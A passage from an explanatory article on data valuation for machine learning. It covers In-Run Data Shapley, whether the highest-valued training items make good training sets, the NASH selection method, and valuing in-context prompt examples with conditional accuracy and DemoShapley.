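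Suppose two copies are the only examples in a batch, and each has a first-order score of 0.10. One alone reduces the loss by 0.09, because curvature subtracts 0.01. Both together reduce it by 0.16, so each gets 0.08. The discount is much smaller than in the three-item example, where the second copy added nothing, because a single small step captures only part of what the model can learn from a copy. Copies in different batches receive no direct discount. But if the model has already learned from the first copy, its gradient on the second is probably smaller, which reduces the second copy's score.

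### Avoiding a separate gradient for every example

Even the first-order score seems to need a separate gradient for every training example. Training software normally computes only their sum, which is much faster. Wang and colleagues use the structure of a network layer to avoid the extra work. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Outer product means that every entry of a multiplies every entry of b. The dot product of two such gradients is then

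(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each full gradient has a million entries, but this formula needs only two dot products of vectors of length 1,000. Ordinary training already produces all four vectors during backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients. The program adds the validation example to the batch, computes the dot products, and uses the same pass to update the parameters.

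The second-order score takes one more backward pass. The computationally intensive part, the product of H and the batch's summed gradient, is the same for every example, so the program computes it only once per step.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. Computing the first-order scores took almost no extra time. Computing the second-order scores about doubled the training time. A direct implementation that computes every gradient separately was more than 30 times slower than either.

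They also compared both approximations with the exact utility on random subsets of a batch. The first-order error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. The second-order errors were below 2% and 4%. (The relative error rises at the lower rate partly because the change in loss, by which it is divided, becomes tiny.)

### What the scores found in the Pile

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small for 20,000 steps on text from the Pile and scored each passage by its effect on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the passages had negative second-order values, although the Pile's creators had already filtered it. Some were plainly useless, such as blank space from a medical archive, meaningless numbers, and symbols left over from web crawling. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect they scored negatively because they differed from the validation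 text.

A new model trained without the negatively scored passages needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Filtering by influence functions, an established approximation of the leave-one-out value, also sped up training, but slightly less. The experiment covers only an early stage of training. At a loss of 3.75, the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of only about 2%. The scored run processed at most about 330 million tokens, with 16 passages of up to 1,024 tokens per step. The result shows that the scores can identify text that slows early learning, but not how much removing that text would improve the final model.

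Another experiment tested whether the scores can be used to identify a source passage after it has been reworded. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite three training passages to different degrees, then used the rewrites as validation examples. The table gives the original passage's average rank among about 320,000 training passages, where 1 is best. BM25 is a standard search method that compares texts by the words they share.

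| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley (second order) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the passage word for word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

In-Run Data Shapley still ranked the original passage in the top 0.05% for a new text on a similar topic, while BM25 no longer ranked it highly. Wang and colleagues argue that the owners of training text may therefore deserve compensation even when a model's output does not resemble their work. Three passages and one small model are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. A high rank also shows only that a passage contributed more than most others, so its absolute contribution could still be tiny. The comparison with influence functions is also slightly uneven, because Wang and colleagues computed those from only the model's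 last linear layers.

### One run, one order, one validation set

Ordinary Data Shapley averages an item's effect over many training runs, while In-Run Data Shapley measures what the item contributed to the steps of one run. Each step starts from the parameters that the full run reached, so the score does not account for how leaving out an item would have changed every later step.

Recomputing the scores for one run gives the same values, but a run with another seed would give different ones. Scores specific to one run suit dividing credit for a model that a company has already built. Someone choosing which data to buy for the next model would prefer values that hold across runs.

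An item's score also depends on when the model sees it. In the GPT-2 run, the average score of a passage shrank towards zero as training went on, because the loss falls fastest at the beginning. When the validation text was about mathematics, the contribution of general web pages was positive in the first steps, then turned negative and settled near zero. Papers from arXiv accounted for a far larger share of the total value than of the data.

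Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measure the effect of timing in another way. They estimate how the final model would differ if an item were removed from the training step that used it, with the batches in all other steps unchanged. For example, an early passage about quantum computing has little influence on the final model if many similar passages follow, because the later ones teach the same things.

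When Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, was trained on 1% of the Pile, influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. Late items thus have a strong influence on the final model, although they earn little credit from In-Run Data Shapley. The results differ because In-Run Data Shapley measures the drop in loss at the moment it happens, while the other method measures the effect that remains in the model when training ends.

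In-Run Data Shapley needs the validation data before training starts because it computes the scores during the run. If the developer later wants to know, for example, which texts contributed to a particular answer, they can only approximate the scores from saved copies of the model. The method of Wang, Song and colleagues avoids this by storing a compressed vector for each training item that summarizes the item's effect on the final parameters. It then takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient on any later test example.

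The formulas above assume that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, is SGD. The GPT-2 experiments instead used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that is common for language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so an example's effect is no longer proportional to its own gradient. The scores therefore measure contributions to SGD steps that the run never took. The small approximation errors were also measured against SGD steps, so they do not show how accurate the scores are for AdamW. The gains from filtering the Pile suggest that the scores are useful anyway, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) aims to adapt the method to Adam.

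## Do the highest-valued training items make a better training set?

Once every training item has a value, a developer can try to improve the training set by removing the lowest-valued items or by keeping only the m highest-valued items, which is called top-m selection. The two methods differ only in where they cut the ranking. Removing the lowest-valued items works fairly well when some of the data is faulty. When the data is clean, top-m selection often does no better than choosing items at random.

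### Finding faulty items

In the test of mislabelled data described earlier, Ghorbani and Zou planted 600 wrong labels among 3,000 emails, 100 among 1,000 flower photographs, and 100 among 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts. In all three datasets, inspecting items from lowest to highest Data Shapley value uncovered the wrong labels after fewer inspections than using the leave-one-out order or a random one. Ghorbani and Zou also added white noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. The average value of the noisy images fell relative to the clean ones, and it fell further as the noise increased.

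Wang and Jia's search for flipped labels, mentioned earlier, is the broadest comparison of weightings on this task, covering 13 datasets. They mislabelled a tenth of the data and flagged the same number of items, so the F1 score equals the share of flipped labels that a method caught. Random flagging would score about 0.10.

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
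| Wind | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| CPU | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Phoneme | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Apsfail | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Pol | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Vehicle | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Creditcard | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Click | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

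The Shapley value scores slightly higher on average than the Banzhaf value, although Wang and Jia conclude that the Banzhaf value performs best overall. The Banzhaf value wins on eight datasets, mostly by small margins, while the Shapley value wins by 0.09 to 0.21 on Fraud, Wind, 2DPlanes and CPU. On Fraud, Wind and CPU, the two versions of Beta Shapley that favour small subsets also beat the Banzhaf value, which puts almost no weight on such subsets. This suggests that small subsets were especially good at exposing wrong labels in those datasets. Leave-one-out barely improves on chance.

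The method is also far from reliable at finding wrong labels. In a CIFAR-10 training set of 2,000 images, 200 of them mislabeled, checking the 200 images with the lowest Shapley values would have found about 30 of the wrong labels. Checking 200 images at random would have found about 20.

### From finding faults to better models

Ghorbani and Zou trained one model to predict breast cancer and another to predict skin cancer, using records from 1,000 patients in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Accuracy fell when they removed the most valuable patients from the training data first, and it rose when they removed the least valuable first. They measured accuracy on patients whose records they had not used to compute the values.

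They also simulated recruiting new patients. They trained a random forest to predict a patient's value from the patient's features and diagnosis, and used it to rank 2,000 candidates. Adding candidates from highest to lowest predicted value raised accuracy faster than adding them at random, and adding those with low predicted values could make the model worse.

The largest gains came from training data that matched the task poorly. For a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 training images from a web search and tested the model on images that experts had taken and labelled. They removed every image with a negative value and, among the rest, gave higher-valued images more weight. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 37.8%, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The same treatment raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% on a test set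 balanced by sex and skin colour. All the images with negative values showed men, who made up 79% of the training data. Both experiments combined removal with reweighting, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed. The gain from pruning the Pile, described earlier, also came from dropping negatively scored data.

Gains are smaller when nobody has deliberately added errors to the data and it already fits the task. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on the same 13 datasets, sampling higher-valued items more often. Compared with treating all items alike, Banzhaf values raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average and Shapley values by 0.8 points. Shapley values lowered accuracy on four datasets, including Fraud, the dataset on which they had been best at finding flipped labels.

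### Why faulty items are easy to separate

Wang and colleagues, who devised the three-item example, explain why values work well on faulty data. Suppose that a dataset consists of k clean items and some faulty ones, and that replacing a faulty item with a clean one never lowers the utility. For every faulty item i, every clean item j and every subset S that contains neither,

v(S ∪ {i}) ≤ v(S ∪ {j})

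Wang and colleagues prove that the k items with the highest Shapley values are then the best possible training set of size k.

The proof starts from desirability, the property of semivalues described earlier, which implies that no clean item has a lower value than a faulty one. In any set of k items that includes faulty ones, swapping a faulty item for a missing clean one never lowers the utility. Enough swaps turn the set into the k clean items, so no set of that size has higher utility.

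The first step also holds for leave-one-out, but leave-one-out can give a clean and a faulty item the same value when the Shapley value would not. The Shapley value gives every subset some weight, so the two items can tie only if they are interchangeable in every subset. Leave-one-out uses a single subset, so it can give zero both to a harmless copy and to a wrongly labelled item whose effect the rest of the data hides.

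The condition is plausible for flipped labels but less so for milder faults. A blurred photograph of a rare bird may be more useful than a sharp one of a bird that already appears a hundred times. The theorem also covers only a training set of exactly k items. If a developer can use only half of the clean items, the theorem does not help choose which half.

### Equal values, different sets

The three-item example, in which A and B are copies, shows what can go wrong when all the items are good. If each item instead held data from a different source, the utility of a subset would be its size divided by three.

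| Subset | A and B are copies | All three differ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A and C | 1 | 2/3 |
| B and C | 1 | 2/3 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

Every item has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. If all three differ, any pair is as good as any other. If A and B are copies, a developer who keeps two items should include C, but the equal values don't distinguish C from A or B. Top-2 selection has to break a three-way tie at random, so its expected utility is 8/9, the same as for a random pair.

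A small change makes top-2 selection worse than random. Suppose the first two sources supply 70% of the validation examples instead of two thirds. A and B are then worth 0.35 each and C is worth 0.30, so top-2 selection picks the two copies and scores 0.7, while a random pair scores 0.9 on average. Each copy gets half the credit for the larger part of the task, which is still more than C's value, although the second copy adds nothing to the score.

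### No better than chance, over all utilities

Wang and colleagues generalize the example by proving that the items' Shapley values alone cannot determine which of two training sets has the higher utility. For any list of Shapley values and any two different sets, neither of them empty or containing every item, there is a utility function with exactly those values under which the first set does at least as well, and another under which the second does better.

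This limits any decision rule. The rule's chance of being right in the worst case where the first set is at least as good, plus its chance of being right in the worst case where the second set is better, can't exceed 1. A coin flip already achieves 1. The theorem extends to leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

This happens because the values compress the utility function and lose information. Three items have seven non-empty subsets, so seven utilities become three values, and for 20 items more than a million utilities become 20 values. For example, a function that equals 1 if a subset contains exactly one of A and B, and 0 otherwise, gives every item a Shapley value of zero. In any order of arrival, whichever of A and B comes first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, and each comes first half the time. C never changes the function. Adding any multiple of this function to a utility therefore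 leaves all the values unchanged. In the table above, the column for copies equals the column for three different items plus one third of this function.

The theorem covers all utility functions, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, and its proof may rely on utilities far outside the range of an accuracy. Under more realistic limits, the items' values can sometimes determine which of two sets is better. For example, suppose that accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when items are added. If item A has a value of 1, it must raise accuracy from 0 to 1 whenever it joins a set, so any set with A has higher accuracy than any set without it. The theorem therefore shows that any guarantee for top-m selection must rest on some assumption about the utility, not that top-m selection fails on real data.

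### Clean data and flipped labels

Wang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 200 points from each of several standard datasets. They estimated Shapley values from 40,000 utility evaluations, enough for 200 complete orderings of the points. For each training-set size, they also drew 50,000 random subsets and recorded their average and best accuracy.

On the original data, the points with the highest Shapley values did slightly better than an average random subset in some cases and worse in others. They fell well short of the best random subset. The advantage of top-m selection grew as more labels were deliberately flipped. With many flipped labels, it matched or beat the best of the 50,000 random subsets. Small neural networks gave similar results.

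Random search does poorly on faulty data, even when it tries many subsets. If 60 of 200 labels are wrong, a random half of the data contains about 30 wrong ones and almost never zero. A ranking that places most of the wrong labels at the bottom easily does better. On clean data there are no wrong labels to rank low, and the quality of a set depends on how well its items complement each other.

If anything, the test favored Data Shapley, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation points they had used to compute the values. The Shapley estimates also took 40,000 training runs. Those runs already measure the accuracy of thousands of subsets, and keeping the best subset of the right size can sometimes work better than selecting the highest-valued items.

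### When a ranking is enough

Top-m selection is certainly optimal for an additive utility, since the best m items are then the m largest amounts. Wang and colleagues show that it remains optimal for a wider class, in which the utility is an increasing function f of a sum:

v(S) = f( w₀ + Σ wᵢ )

Suppose the utility of a subset S is a nondecreasing function of the sum of wᵢ over the items in S, where wᵢ is a fixed weight for item i. For example, accuracy might rise quickly with the first few clean items and then level off. The items interact, because each adds less when many others are present, but replacing an item with one of larger weight never lowers the utility. The Shapley values therefore follow the order of the weights, and the m highest-valued items form a best set of size m, for every m.

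The three-item example is not of this kind because B would need a larger weight than C, since B alone scores higher than C alone. But A and C together score higher than A and B together, so C would also need a larger weight than B.

The accuracy of a kernel classifier on a single validation point belongs to this class. Each training item votes for a label with a strength that depends on its similarity to that point, and the prediction is correct if the right label wins. The utility is therefore a threshold applied to a sum of votes. Accuracy over many validation points generally falls outside the class, because an item that votes strongly on one point may be irrelevant to another.

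Real utilities rarely fit the formula exactly, so Wang and colleagues propose measuring how closely they fit. They train a small neural network to predict the utilities of subsets. The network has the same form as the formula, with a learned weight for each item and a learned increasing function applied to the sum of the weights. They then divide the network's average squared error on unseen subsets by the variance of the utilities. The result, called the normalized fitting residual, is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a model that always predicts the average. The check reuses the subsets already evaluated to estimate the Shapley values, so it doesn't require evaluating new ones.

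Wang and colleagues tested the predictor on 200 noisy versions of each dataset, made by flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels, and selected 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the items. Selection was consistently good when the residual was low. When the residual was high, the results varied widely, since a utility can fall outside the class and still have a good top-m set. The predictor worked within a dataset, where only the noise level changed. Wang and colleagues are less sure that it can compare different datasets, so a developer has no universal cut-off below which the ranking is safe.

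They also connect the residual to how smoothly utility changes, measured by the correlation between a random subset's utility and its utility after some items are switched in or out at random. In their experiments, the residual was smaller when this correlation was stronger. The inequality they prove about this is weak, because its upper bound on the normalized residual is never below one half, even for an additive utility, whose true residual is zero.

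### How redundancy weakens the guarantee

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, approach the problem through diminishing returns. They assume that adding an item never lowers the utility, and that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Curvature measures how far an item's contribution can fall:

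c = 1 − min [ v(N) − v(N without i) ] / v({i})

N is the full set, and the minimum is over all items i. The fraction is the ratio of what an item adds to all the others to what it achieves alone. If c is 0, each item adds the same amount no matter which others are present, so the utility is additive. If c is 1, at least one item adds nothing once all the others are present.

They prove that the m items with the highest values reach at least (1 − c)² of the best possible utility for m items. The argument is short:

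- Every marginal contribution of an item lies between (1 − c) times its solo utility and its full solo utility, so its value, which is an average of these contributions, lies in the same range.
- The chosen set's utility is therefore at least (1 − c) times the sum of its members' values.
- No other m items have a larger sum of values.
- The sum of values of the best set is at least (1 − c) times the sum of its members' solo utilities, which is itself at least as large as the best set's utility.

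With a curvature of 0.1, the guarantee is 81% of the best utility, but with 0.5 it is only 25%. A single exact copy of an item raises the curvature to 1 and reduces the guarantee to zero, as in the three-item example, although even the worst pair there reaches two thirds of the best score. The curvature is also usually close to 1 in a large training set, because most items have leave-one-out values close to zero. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. The bound also doesn't cover data with mislabelled items, which can lower the utility, and top-m selection works best on such data.

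Chi and colleagues made items more alike by moving each one's features towards the average of its neighbours in the same class. They used this mixing as a rough substitute for curvature, which they did not compute. The mean accuracy of sets chosen by Shapley value fell from 0.738 with no mixing to 0.595 with full mixing, where the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley did about equally badly. The decline fits the theory, but mixing also changes the training data, and the figures are plain accuracies rather than shortfalls from the best possible set, so some of the decline might have occurred with any selection method.

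### Valuing items separately for each validation point

In 2026, Tian and colleagues proposed a way to keep Shapley values but drop top-m selection. They attribute the problem with top-m selection to averaging an item's usefulness over all the validation points into one number. In their example from the Pol dataset, two training points had the same value, 0.0036, but their values on individual validation points had a correlation of only 0.18, so the two helped with largely different parts of the task.

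Their method, NASH, computes each item's Shapley value separately for each validation point, with a utility of 1 if the model classifies that point correctly and 0 otherwise. To score a candidate set, it adds up the members' values for each validation point, passes each total through a concave function that rises steeply at first and then flattens, and sums the results. It builds the set greedily, always adding the item that raises this score most.

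Computing a separate value for each validation point needs no extra training runs, because every trained model already makes a prediction for each point. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 items with 5,000 validation points took about 53 seconds.

The three-item example shows why the concave function matters. Take one validation point from each source.

| Item | Point from source 1 | Point from source 2 | Point from source 3 | Average |
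|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Adding up the rows without a concave function would give the ordinary Shapley values again, by linearity, and the three-way tie with them. The version of NASH that performed best in the experiments uses an exponential curve, which is equivalent to scoring each validation point as

1 − exp(−λx)

where x is the total value that the chosen items have for that point and λ sets how quickly the curve flattens. With λ = 2, choosing A or B first adds about 1.26 to the score and choosing C adds 0.86, so the method starts with one of the copies, say A. Adding B next would contribute only 0.47, because the first two points already have a total of 1/2 each. C still contributes 0.86. The method therefore selects A and C, which is a best pair.

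NASH's selection can depend on λ. In the 70% version of the example, where top-2 selection picked both copies, NASH picks C second only if λ is above about 0.58. Below that, the curve is too straight to discount the second copy enough. Tian and colleagues report that NASH beat both top-m and random selection across a wide range of λ in their tests.

### What NASH assumes

The theory behind NASH assumes that each validation point has a threshold, and that the model probably gets the point right if the total value of the chosen items exceeds it. Nobody knows the thresholds in advance, so the concave function represents the probability that a given total exceeds the threshold.

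This picture depends on the assumption that, for a given validation point, each training item either sometimes helps and never hurts, or sometimes hurts and never helps. Tian and colleagues checked this on the Wind dataset with logistic regression, sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of a training item and a validation point. The median violation rate across training items was 0.025%, and the highest was 0.16%. These rates are low partly because most contributions are zero. If 200 items together turn a wrong prediction into a right one, their net contributions average 0.5%, so the median violation rate is about a twentieth of that average. That is still small, but the check covered only one dataset and a simple model.

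Tian and colleagues use the assumption to derive a bound on how often the threshold rule fails. For choosing 400 of 2,000 items, with values drawn from an assumed distribution, they put the failure probability at about 0.4%. This figure is best read as an estimate, because the proof uses an inequality for independently chosen items but applies it only to sets whose prediction is already known to be right or wrong, and the items in those sets are no longer independent.

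A standard result guarantees that the greedy step reaches at least 63% of the highest possible score if no item has a negative value for any validation point. Real data breaks this condition. The submodularity ratio measures the effect, and is close to 1 when a function nearly follows diminishing returns. On the Wind dataset, the estimated ratio was −6.28 for all the data, 0.63 after removing the 10% of items with the lowest Shapley values, and 0.85 after removing 20%. Harmful items cause most of the departure from diminishing returns, and a greedy search would seldom pick them anyway. In tests, greedy search scored much higher than any of 100,000 random subsets. The guarantee applies to this score, not to the accuracy of the trained model.

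### How NASH performed

Tian and colleagues compared NASH with random selection and top-m selection by Data Shapley. Their smaller tests used logistic regression on 200 training points. The larger ones were the FreeShap experiments mentioned earlier, in which BERT and Llama-2-7B learned to classify movie reviews and sentence pairs. In the main experiments, NASH gave higher accuracy than every other method at every selection size.

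Data Shapley itself did better on some of the language datasets than on the small ones, and on two it beat several alternatives, including influence functions. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the language data varying in quality even without planted errors. When they flipped labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues had found, but NASH still did better than Data Shapley.

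NASH also improved selection with other semivalues, namely the Banzhaf value and several versions of Beta Shapley, but weightings that favour large subsets, such as Beta(1,16), still performed poorly. Weightings that favour small subsets did well when a small share of the data was selected but fell behind as that share grew. The Shapley value was best overall.

The published curves show accuracy on validation data. NASH uses detailed information about how each item affects each validation point, so part of its lead may come from fitting those points closely. Measuring accuracy on a separate test set would show whether it does.

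### Comparisons across many methods

To measure how much existing methods could improve, Chi and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the order of adding items that gives the highest accuracy averaged over all set sizes. This solves the problem exactly but needs the utility of every subset, so it is feasible only for small sets of items. They then compared this optimum with nine existing ways of choosing data, most of them in OpenDataVal, a public collection of valuation methods. The table shows the best existing method for each dataset and how far it fell short of the optimum.

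| Dataset | Best possible average accuracy | Best existing method | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | 0.741 | Beta Shapley | 9.6% |
| nomao | 0.842 | Data Shapley | 12.0% |
| bbc-embeddings | 0.698 | Data Shapley | 23.8% |
| MiniBooNE | 0.753 | Data Shapley | 9.3% |
| digits | 0.177 | AME | 17.2% |
| election | 0.549 | Influence function | 17.5% |
| electricity | 0.681 | Beta Shapley | 9.7% |
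| fried | 0.736 | Random | 8.4% |

AME is another average of marginal contributions, estimated from randomized experiments. Semivalue methods did best on most of the datasets, but on the fried dataset no valuation method beat a random order. The optimum is hard to match because it uses the true utility of every subset.

In a second test, Chi and colleagues selected 500 points. Their method links each training point to nearby validation points of the same class, then greedily picks the training point that covers the most validation points not yet covered. Like NASH, it gives little or no credit for helping the same validation point twice. Its accuracy averaged 0.828 over eight datasets, against 0.821 for Beta Shapley and 0.820 for Data Shapley. Random selection came second on three of the eight.

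Each method could use 1,000 training runs, enough for at most two complete orderings of the 500 or more items, so the Shapley estimates must have been very noisy. The comparison measures how well the methods do with that few runs, and exact Shapley values might have done better or worse.

The gains were also small at a larger scale. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000. They chose the examples with a version of their coverage method based on the similarity between texts. The model averaged 63.9% on three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, compared with 62.8% when the examples were chosen at random. Each average varied by about 0.3 points between training seeds. The comparison did not include any semivalue method.

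## How are examples placed in a prompt valued and chosen?

Developers usually have many more examples than they can use in one prompt, and which ones they choose can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2022) gave GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, random sets of four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify new ones. Its accuracy averaged 78% over 50 such prompts but was only 51% with the worst one, barely better than guessing.

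Valuing examples in a prompt differs from valuing training data in the computation required, the size of the subsets and the role of order. Evaluating a subset takes one model call per validation question instead of a training run. A prompt also has room for only K examples, often three to eight, so subsets of about that size matter most and an example's performance alongside hundreds of others is irrelevant.

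Order matters because the model reads the examples in sequence, so one subset can have a different utility in each arrangement. Averaging over random arrangements gives each subset a single utility, but that average may not match the utility of a particular prompt. The position of the whole block of examples also matters, at least for small models. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the examples opened the prompt and 41% when they came at the end. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 83% and 82% in the same two positions.

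### Conditional accuracy

Chang and Jia sample many prompts of K random examples in random order and measure each prompt's accuracy on the validation questions. Their main score for an example, which they call conditional accuracy, is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it.

The score ranks examples exactly as a more familiar comparison would. Let a be the average accuracy of the prompts that contain an example, b the average of those that do not, and E the average of all prompts. With N candidates, a random prompt contains the example with probability K/N, so

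E = (K/N) a + (1 − K/N) b

Solving for b and subtracting it from a gives

a − b = (a − E) / (1 − K/N)

E, K and N are the same for every example, so ranking by a gives the same order as ranking by a − b. With 1,000 candidates and four examples per prompt, the divisor 1 − K/N is 0.996, so a − b nearly equals a − E.

Both averages cover prompts of exactly K examples, so a − b measures the effect of replacing another example with this one, not the effect of making the prompt longer. In the three-item example with K = 2, the pairs score 2/3 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. The average a is 5/6 for A and 1 for C, and E is 8/9, so a − b is −1/6 for A (and for B) and 1/3 for C. A's score is negative although A never lowers the utility of any subset it joins. Adding A to one other item raises the utility by 1/3 on average, but swapping A into a pair lowers it by 1/6 on average because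 A sometimes replaces C.

The scores a − b always add up to zero over the whole pool. An example with a negative score is worse than a typical replacement but may still be better than no example. Even if every example in the pool harms the model, about half of them will have positive scores. Whether the examples help or harm can be determined only by comparing with the prompt that has no examples.

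Chang and Jia connect their score to Data Shapley by assigning zero utility to every subset that does not have exactly K members. An item's Shapley value is then (a − b)/N, so both scores rank items the same way. The last line of their derivation has a sign error, but it does not affect the ranking. The connection is only formal, since a prompt with three examples is not worthless when K is four. The ordinary Shapley value would use the actual accuracy of shorter prompts.

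### A weight for each example in each position

Conditional accuracy averages over positions and records only whether each answer is right. Chang and Jia's second method instead uses a linear surrogate to predict the margin on each validation question, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. The surrogate gives each example a separate weight for each position in the prompt, so with 1,000 candidates and four positions, each question has 4,000 weights.

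An example's score is the number of positive weights it has over all questions and positions. Chang and Jia found that this count worked better than averaging the weights. With the count, examples that help a little on many questions score higher than those that help a lot on a few.

The surrogate predicted margins well on 5,000 prompts not used to fit it, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. This suggests that the examples interacted little, apart from the effect of the pattern of labels in the prompt (such as two positive reviews followed by two negative ones). Chang and Jia fitted separate weights for each pattern because the pattern alone strongly affects the answers, so the surrogate did not have to represent that effect as a sum over examples.

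### The gains on GPT-J and OPT-13B

Chang and Jia tested both methods on five classification tasks. For each task they scored about 1,000 candidates, kept the 20 highest-scoring ones, balanced across labels, and drew 50 random prompts from those 20. They measured accuracy on 1,000 separate test questions. The table shows the results for GPT-J with conditional accuracy.

| Task | All candidates: average | All candidates: worst prompt | Selected 20: average | Selected 20: worst prompt |
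|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 77.8 | 50.8 | 86.7 | 68.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 61.0 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 61.1 |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 59.8 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
| Scicite (purpose of a citation) | 43.8 | 33.6 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 83.5 | 70.4 | 87.3 | 70.5 |

Averaged over the tasks, choosing examples by conditional accuracy raised accuracy from 65.2% to 72.4% on GPT-J and from 63.8% to 72.0% on OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The linear surrogate, which also tracks positions, reached 72.4% and 69.1%, so tracking positions brought no overall gain. It did help when Chang and Jia filled a prompt with four reviews that all had the same label. GPT-J then scored about 52% with random examples, 61% with those chosen by conditional accuracy and 71% with those chosen by the surrogate.

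Selecting examples did not always make performance stable. On Subj, the worst prompt still performed at chance for both models, and on GPT-J the spread between prompts was slightly wider after selection.

Scoring each example by the model's accuracy with only that example in the prompt worked much worse, averaging 67.0% on GPT-J. This can fail, as in the three-item example, where A and B score highest alone but make the worst pair.

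Chang and Jia also looked for traits that the best examples share. Sets of these examples were no more diverse than random sets, and sometimes less diverse, which is surprising given how much redundancy hurts the selection of training data. Some helpful examples had wrong labels. In one test, Chang and Jia paired every input with every possible label and used the score to choose among all the pairs. The selected sets averaged 71.3% accuracy on GPT-J, still well above random prompts with correct labels. On BoolQ, about half of the 20 chosen pairs had the wrong label, and correcting them lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 1.9 points. BoolQ was unusual, since nearly all the labels chosen on SST-2 and Subj were right.

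An example that works well in one model's prompt is often ordinary in another's. Example scores from GPT-J and OPT-13B correlated at 0.46 on AGNews, 0.15 on SST-2 and about zero on Subj and Scicite, and the two models' top 20 examples had between one and four in common. A developer who changes models will probably need to value the examples again.

The valuation took a lot of computation for the size of the gain. Chang and Jia sampled 40,000 to 100,000 prompts per task. For a two-label task, they tested each prompt on 100 validation questions, so 100,000 prompts took ten million model calls. The longest case took more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that the methods need at least 10,000 prompts. Fewer prompts would give noisier averages. Even with 10,000, an example that appears in 40 of them has an average with a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, if prompt accuracy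 has a standard deviation of 11 points, as on SST-2.

Using more examples often helps with less computation than choosing them. With 24 random examples, GPT-J reached 85.8% on SST-2, compared with 86.7% with four chosen ones. On Subj it reached 77.1% with 24 random examples and 70.5% with chosen ones. But four or fewer chosen examples did better than 24 random ones on three of the five tasks.

### DemoShapley

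*DemoShapley* adapts permutation sampling to prompts. Each round starts with just the task instructions and adds only K random candidates, one at a time. Unlike conditional accuracy, the method compares prompts of different lengths, including one with no examples, so it can detect examples that are worse than none. Beta-DemoShapley, following Kwon and Zou, gives more weight to the effect of adding an example to a short prompt.

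The procedure stops after K examples, so, as with the fixed cut-off for training data described earlier, it estimates a semivalue for small subsets, not the Shapley value for the whole pool. It also adds each new example at the end of the prompt, so it always measures an example's contribution in the last position.

The published algorithm may distort the values because it leaves any change in accuracy smaller than a threshold out of the average, instead of counting it as zero. In the three-item example with K = 3 and a threshold of 0.1, A's credits of zero would be dropped, and its value would be 2/3 instead of 1/3. A would then rank well above C, although the two have equal Shapley values.

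The paper compares the scores on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using three tasks: detecting toxic text, predicting income and recognizing emotions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six combinations of model and task. Good scores should produce high accuracy in the first column and low accuracy in the second.

| Score | Adding the highest-valued examples | Adding the lowest-valued examples |
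|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 69.0 | 32.9 |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 69.2 | 32.3 |
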